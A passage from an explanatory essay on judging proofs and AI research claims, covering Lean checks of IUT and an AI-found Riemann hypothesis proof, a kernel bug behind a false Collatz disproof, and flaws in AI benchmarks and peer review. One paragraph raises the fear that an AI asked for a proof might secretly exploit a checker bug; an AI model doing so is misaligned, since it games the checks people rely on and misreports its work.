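Mochizuki also wants to use Lean, but mainly to explain his argument to mathematicians who, in his view, keep misreading it. He wrote in April 2026 that IUT's logic is "rather simple", so checking it isn't Lean's main attraction for people who work on the theory. His group has written code for the last part of the argument. He thinks this code records the logic in a form nobody can deny, but describes it as skeletal and not yet ready for the public.

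Skeletal code can help show exactly where people disagree. It can't settle the disagreement if it assumes the disputed step, because Lean will accept a proof that the conclusion follows *if* the assumption holds. Topaz had written an outline of the argument up to the "wall", and Mochizuki's side wrote code to fill the gap. Project LANA welcomed the exchange but found that too much of the new code was still a black box, whose contents nobody had spelled out.

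Partial code also loses some of Lean's main advantage. A complete proof of abc would let outsiders ignore IUT's special definitions, but a proof of Corollary 3.12 alone would not, because its statement uses those definitions. Mochizuki expects his own research group will have to write the outline code for the most disputed parts. Other specialists would then have to check that its definitions match the published theory, and they could repeat the 2018 dispute.

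### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians confirmed a much more famous result in about a day. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The certification came the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

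- The statement was right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- The code compiled. Dozens of people had run it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proved that statement and not a similar one, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof was valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers, some of them written by third parties in other programming languages.

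Andrew Sutherland of MIT was publishing results within hours of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compile and that a separately written checker called nanoda accepts the whole proof after about 28 minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran another set of checks and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat them. Both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but the checkers, not Claude, determine whether the proof is valid.

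People were sure the Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was right well before they understood it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft explanation that still takes 13 statements from the Lean code without proving them on paper. By contrast, some mathematicians have studied IUT for over a decade and feel they understand it, but they haven't produced a proof that a computer can check.

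The Riemann hypothesis was easier to certify because Alpöge supplied a complete formal proof of a statement that outsiders had already vetted. Lean could also certify abc if someone supplied such a proof. It can't decide whether an incomplete argument could be completed, and failing to formalize such an argument doesn't show that it is wrong.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's own checker can be wrong too. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

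On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, but Lean's kernel accepted it only because of a bug. According to de Moura's account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, for certain complicated definitions the kernel built a simpler auxiliary version and checked that instead. It didn't check anything left out of that version, so it could miss a nonsensical expression.

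Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported it on 28 July. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the bug could have "proved" any theorem. The developers produced a fix within an hour. They acknowledge in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) that the bug worked even against Comparator, the recommended safeguard.

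A week-old version of a second checker, nanoda, also accepted the false proof. It should have caught the proof because it inspected the place the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited that bug by hiding an expression in the place the kernel skipped that the old version would accept. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug the week before, so the latest version was safe. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the design. Copying makes shared faults much more likely, but the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared faults even though they were written separately.

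So the incident supports using several checkers, but it also shows that their number alone is a poor guide to safety. A false proof had to exploit two different bugs to get past both the kernel and nanoda, but only one to get past the kernel and lean4lean. Lean's developers have since turned the bug into a public test. In the results for Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries reject the false proof, including current versions of the kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. An old version of the kernel still accepts it.

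Six days before this fix, the developers had repaired another such bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, 2026). That bug did not affect Comparator. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner recalls a short spike in such discoveries that year, as AI models became good at finding bugs. Some people feared that an AI asked for a proof might secretly exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to, but he has an interest in Lean's reputation, and a successful exploit might go unnoticed.

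Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Someone still has to trust the program that checked con-leche's own proof, but a bug in con-leche would now have to get past that program too. An outsider judging a Lean proof can easily take the precaution of running the latest versions of at least two checkers whose programmers didn't copy from each other.

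## Judging published AI research

An outsider can check a complete Lean proof without trusting the person who wrote it. But most AI research consists of experiments, and the people who propose a new method usually test it themselves. They also choose and run the baseline, the older or simpler method that the new one has to beat. They may spend weeks tuning their own method but have little reason to spend as long on the baseline.

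AI companies often control even more of the process. A laboratory may build a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems), score its own models on it and announce the results on its own website without peer review. Some independent evaluators keep their test questions secret, a practice examined in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Secrecy stops developers from training models on the answers, but it also stops outsiders from checking the quality of the questions and scoring.

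AI research also has advantages that most of the specialties in earlier sections lacked. Many researchers publish their code, and some publish the trained model itself, so a critic can often repeat a test in hours or days. Rival laboratories and research groups have a motive to look for mistakes, and several of the problems below were found within months because someone looked for them.

### Baselines that score too low

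In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve the reasoning of language models through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many problems and rewards strengthen the behavior that earned them. In one of the papers, "Spurious Rewards", researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 28.8 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.6.

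The paper reported a score of about 49 percent for the untrained model. Another group had tested the same model on the same problems with standard settings and got 64.3 percent. Chandak and colleagues found similar gaps in most of the seven papers. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when run properly.

The untrained models may have lost marks for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. The researchers might have phrased the questions in an unsuitable format, cut off long answers, or used software that failed to recognise correct answers. Training that mainly taught a model to present its answers in the expected form would raise its score without improving its reasoning.

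A weakness of this comparison is that the trained model was tested under one group's settings and the untrained model under another's. Better settings might have raised both scores by 15 points and left the gain unchanged. Running both models under the same settings would test this, but as far as Chandak and colleagues knew, the trained models had not been released. So the analysis shows that the papers gave poor evidence of a gain, but not how large the real gain was. *Mirage or Method?*, presented at the AI conference ICLR in 2026, connects the conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. That fits the finding in "Spurious Rewards" that the odd rewards often failed with models from other families.

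### A 12-point gain that shrinks to two

Suppose a paper reports that a new method lifts accuracy on a 500-question test from 50 to 62 percent. Someone else then runs the baseline properly and gets 60 percent. If the method's own score stands, the gain is 2 points, a sixth of what the paper claimed. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

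The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the method may not help at all. The researchers would need about 9,300 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points in this way.

Comparing the answers question by question would be a more sensitive test, because both models answered the same questions. If the new method got 40 questions right that the baseline missed, and missed 30 that the baseline got right, it would still be ahead by 10 questions, or 2 points. The standard error would fall to 1.7 points, but the interval would run from about −1 to +5, which still doesn't rule out no difference.

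The original gain of 12 points was nearly four standard errors, so it would easily have passed a significance test. Such a test accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for a badly run baseline.

### Testing everyone in the same way

The 64.3 percent score came from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), who reran many published models under one protocol in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They first measured how much the same model's score can vary. The popular benchmark AIME'24 has 30 questions from an American mathematics competition, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Models also choose their words partly at random. Across 20 runs of each of nine models, scores on the smallest tests varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different group of computers changed the score by up to 8 points.

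The team then tested each model with the same software and the settings that suited it best, and averaged ten runs on the smaller tests. These are some of the results for models that other researchers had trained, by reinforcement learning, from a small model called R1-Distill:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (the baseline) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
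| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain. DeepScaleR was the only model in this group that clearly improved across the benchmarks.

They also concluded that reinforcement learning tends to overfit, or tune a model to familiar questions, because several gains shrank on the newer exam. The evidence is thin. FastCuRL's lead over the baseline fell from 7.6 to 4.7 points, a drop of less than one question on a 30-question exam, and DeepScaleR's lead hardly changed.

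The same study also answers part of the question that Chandak and colleagues had to leave open. On MATH-500, three reinforcement learning methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3 percent to between 76.5 and 79.4 percent. These methods came from other groups and used ordinary rewards, so the results provide little evidence about random rewards. But they show that reinforcement learning can improve on a properly run baseline by 12 to 15 points.

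Whether that gain is useful depends on the alternatives. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which anyone could download, scored 82.9 percent. A researcher studying how training works might reasonably start from the raw model, but someone who just wants a good model should compare the newly trained model with the best one available.

Even a shared protocol can miss unfair comparisons. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists three: giving the trained model more computation than the baseline, counting it as progress when a model guesses at questions it used to decline, and testing on questions that were in the training data. Rerunning the published code would reproduce all three problems exactly.

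### Private tests on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote, and companies advertise their rankings. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of the time. The questions come from the public and keep changing, so the Arena avoids some of the problems of a fixed benchmark.

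In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies had been testing several unreleased versions at once. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The Arena published scores only for released models, so a company could try many versions and release the one that happened to do best.

The team measured the benefit by entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

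In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. They were right that the 17-point difference could easily be noise, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that enters several copies and keeps the best score benefits from noise. The programmer Simon Willison similarly thought the operators' first response had skipped the paper's most interesting point.

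The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. The paper's simulation is a poor guide because its results are reported inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary, and estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

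A rough calculation suggests that both sides have a point. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, wide enough that the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would narrow the margins, which probably explains the operators' lower figure, and new votes after release would gradually remove the error. The boost matters most at launch, when journalists and customers pay attention. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. That is a sensible remedy, though a company could still test 10 versions without triggering it.

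Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models had received 8.9 percent of the Arena's data, while LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. LMArena included models whose developers publish the trained weights but not everything else. Singh and colleagues counted those separately, at 29.7 percent. Their two figures add up to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's.

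A company can reasonably enter the best of several versions of a model in a ranking if the versions really differ and it releases the winner. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena leaderboard in April 2025 with a version tuned for conversation, but Meta released a different version for download. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when the Arena later tested it, so it helps to check that the ranked model is the one released.

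### An independent score for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 could solve more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10 percent, according to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana.

OpenAI may have reported its results accurately. In December it had also published a lower score, which matched Epoch's. The version behind the high score used more computing power than the one OpenAI released. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used a different selection of problems or a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its attempts. Still, only the lower score was much use to customers judging the product.

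A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a benchmark of real software bugs on which OpenAI reported 76.3 percent for GPT-5.1 and Epoch measured 68 percent. With about 500 bugs, that gap is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. gu-log attributes the gap to the scaffold. This is plausible, because The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch found changing the scaffold alone moved one model's score on this benchmark by up to 15 points. However, Epoch had also dropped some unreliable tasks, so the scaffold may not account for all of the gap.

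Independent testers can get things wrong too. The same article describes tests of GLM-4.6, a model that many companies host, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model scored around 80 percent through some hosts and below 40 percent through others, because of faults such as cut-off or empty responses. Someone who tested it through only one of the faulty hosts could have wrongly concluded that its developer had exaggerated its performance.

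AI developers don't seem to inflate their scores routinely, at least on well-known tests. Epoch AI ran GPQA on a selection of top models and found no statistically significant differences between its scores and the ones developers had reported. The comparison could have missed gaps of a few points, but it is good evidence against large exaggeration on a benchmark that rivals can easily rerun. It is weaker evidence about benchmarks that only one company can run.

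### Too many papers to review

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which are struggling to review everything they receive. Bianchi and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for its 2026 meeting, and they also found that the number of mistakes in published papers had risen. ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, more than in all its previous years combined.

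ICML, another large AI conference, had about 17,000 reviewers for 24,000 papers in 2026. At that ratio, ICLR would need more than 42,000 reviewers. In a post about the new total, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) called reviewing by AI "completely insane" and suggested that conferences invite their speakers instead. Inviting speakers would save reviewers' time but give even more power to the people who already decide whose work matters.

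ICLR's organisers have tried to limit submissions instead. About 20 percent of the 2026 papers had no author who was also a reviewer for the conference. The organisers rejected a quarter of these papers without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among their authors. For 2027 an author may submit only one paper of this kind, and no more than 20 papers in total. The organisers acknowledge that some of the 2026 papers in this group were excellent, so the rule will probably keep out some good work by newcomers. It also gives outsiders a reason to add a qualified reviewer's name to a paper the reviewer did not help write.

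AI can help authors find errors before they submit. ICLR has offered them Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which comments privately on drafts. ICLR (2026) reports that in an earlier trial at ICML, 35.4 percent of survey respondents with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Google helped write ICLR's announcement, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey. Even so, a fair number of authors had been about to submit theoretical work with significant gaps.

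Reviewers use AI as well, with or without permission. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI or to a policy that allowed limited help. Scores and decisions were almost the same under both policies. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI, and 36.5 percent of the others said they had used it in ways the rules forbade. Because so many reviewers broke the rules, the trial is better evidence about the policies than about AI's effect on reviews. It also did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors.

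ICLR's organisers say one purpose of peer review is to show non-experts which research is credible. For now, acceptance at a large AI conference is fairly weak evidence that anyone has checked a paper's results.

### A conference track for refutations

Published mistakes are also hard to correct. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) complain that most conferences have no editors who can withdraw a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction. Critics often end up writing blog posts or arguing on social media.

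Several of their examples involve baselines. In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper on a method of condensing training data that was supposed to protect people's privacy. Critics replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that a standard older method beat it. In another case, a researcher found that the developers of a new training algorithm had tuned the standard one badly. He reported this only on Twitter, because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

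One proposal is for conferences to create a track for critiques, which would be reviewed and published with the same prestige as other papers. Researchers would take part in reviewing critiques of their work, and could also submit critiques of their own papers. The track would cover more than failed reproductions, because an accurate result can still be used to support a misleading conclusion. For instance, several well-known papers predicted that AI models would quickly deteriorate as they learned from text written by earlier models. In their experiments, each new model learned only from the previous one's output. When other researchers mixed in real data, they found little or no decline.

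Schaeffer and colleagues use some of their own critiques as examples, so they have an interest in the matter. They also admit that part of their evidence is anecdotal. The track would need reviewers when conferences are already short of them, and companies might use it to attack rivals. But a critique that comes with code is often quick to check, and correcting an influential paper can keep many researchers from building on its errors.

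Conferences have taken a smaller step in this direction. Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, reports that NeurIPS 2026 asked authors to state their type of contribution, with negative results as a recognised type, and told reviewers to judge novelty by that type's standards. This should make failed replications easier to publish. But it doesn't link them to the papers they contradict, so readers may still find the original and miss the refutation, as happened with beta amyloid.

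### When authors may not understand their own papers

AI has also made it possible to write a paper on an important problem without understanding the problem. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 to deal with this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the reasons for them:

- Each author may submit at most five papers, so that the committee has time to discuss them.
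- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so that people have to stand behind their work.
- An author must record a talk explaining the paper, its context and its main ideas.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must say how they used it.

The talk is the most unusual requirement. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes, and a human author must give it and be visible in the recording. The talk can't correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

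This rule helps only indirectly in deciding whether a theorem is true. An author who can't explain the key step is less likely to have noticed a hole in it, so a good talk is mildly reassuring when nobody else has checked the proof. But an author could memorize an AI-written script, and a bad talk doesn't make a correct proof wrong. If a paper comes with a complete machine-checked proof of the right statement, the quality of the talk is no longer evidence about whether the theorem is true.

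The committee says it wants speakers who can answer questions about their work, as well as correct papers. The rule is reasonable given that aim, though it will be hard on people who are better at proving theorems than at explaining them. Making every submission public may do more than the rule to expose errors, because anyone can then look for them.

The new rules did not keep STOC submissions down. The conference received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or more without new rules. The committee's list of submissions has 1,665 papers.

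### What laboratories let outsiders see and say

Anyone can test an AI model that is already on sale, and governments have begun to do so. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint British and American study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Part of the study compares the model with others on turning a known software flaw into a working attack. But evaluators need a company's cooperation to test a model before its release or to see how it was trained, and the company can set conditions in return.

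For a time, readers thought OpenAI had nothing to do with the FrontierMath benchmark. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that a contract had prevented Epoch from saying so earlier. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems as a safeguard. Nothing suggests that OpenAI cheated, and its launch score for o3 would have been odd if it had.

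An outside reviewer's right to publish matters as much as its access to the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and could read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't see. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. By the definitions in the IEEE standard for checking software, METR had technical independence but lacked full managerial independence.

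A report that needs approval can still be honest, and METR deserves credit for telling readers that approval was required. But outsiders cannot see what a laboratory has removed, or which reports were never published. If laboratories approve favourable reports more readily than critical ones, the published reports will be biased in the same way as the antidepressant trials were, even if every sentence in them is true.

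*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes shared tests, with results published in joint reports that the laboratories would sign, and cites car safety as a precedent. Euro NCAP has published crash ratings since 1997. Manufacturers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. They now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Crash testers can buy a car and test it without the manufacturer's help, but evaluators can't buy an unreleased AI model, so their rights have to come from a contract or a law.

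If an outside evaluation doesn't disclose who paid for it or whether the laboratory could change or block the report, it is safest to assume the laboratory had some control.

### How far to rely on an AI claim

The checklist below lists the most serious problems first, so a reader can work down it and stop at the first row that fits the claim. For the 12-point gain in the worked example, that is the top row, because the baseline was 10 points too low.

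| What the reader finds | How far to rely on the claim |
|---|---|
| The baseline scores well below what other groups get from the same model, or the gain could easily be chance | Don't rely on the gain |
| The developer tested a version that users can't get, or could pick the best of an unknown number of scores | Don't use the score to choose between models |
| Only the authors have run the test, and outsiders can't repeat it | Treat the claim as a lead to follow up, even if a conference accepted the paper |
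| Only the authors have run the test, but they have released the code, the model and its answers | Use it provisionally, and rerun the main comparison before spending much on it |
| An independent group ran the method and a well-tuned baseline under the same settings and found a similar gain | Rely on it for similar models and tasks |
| Several independent groups found the gain with different models and with questions written after the training ended | Rely on it more widely |
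| Anyone can verify the result directly, as with a complete formal proof of a vetted statement or the attack on HAWK | Rely on it, whoever produced it |
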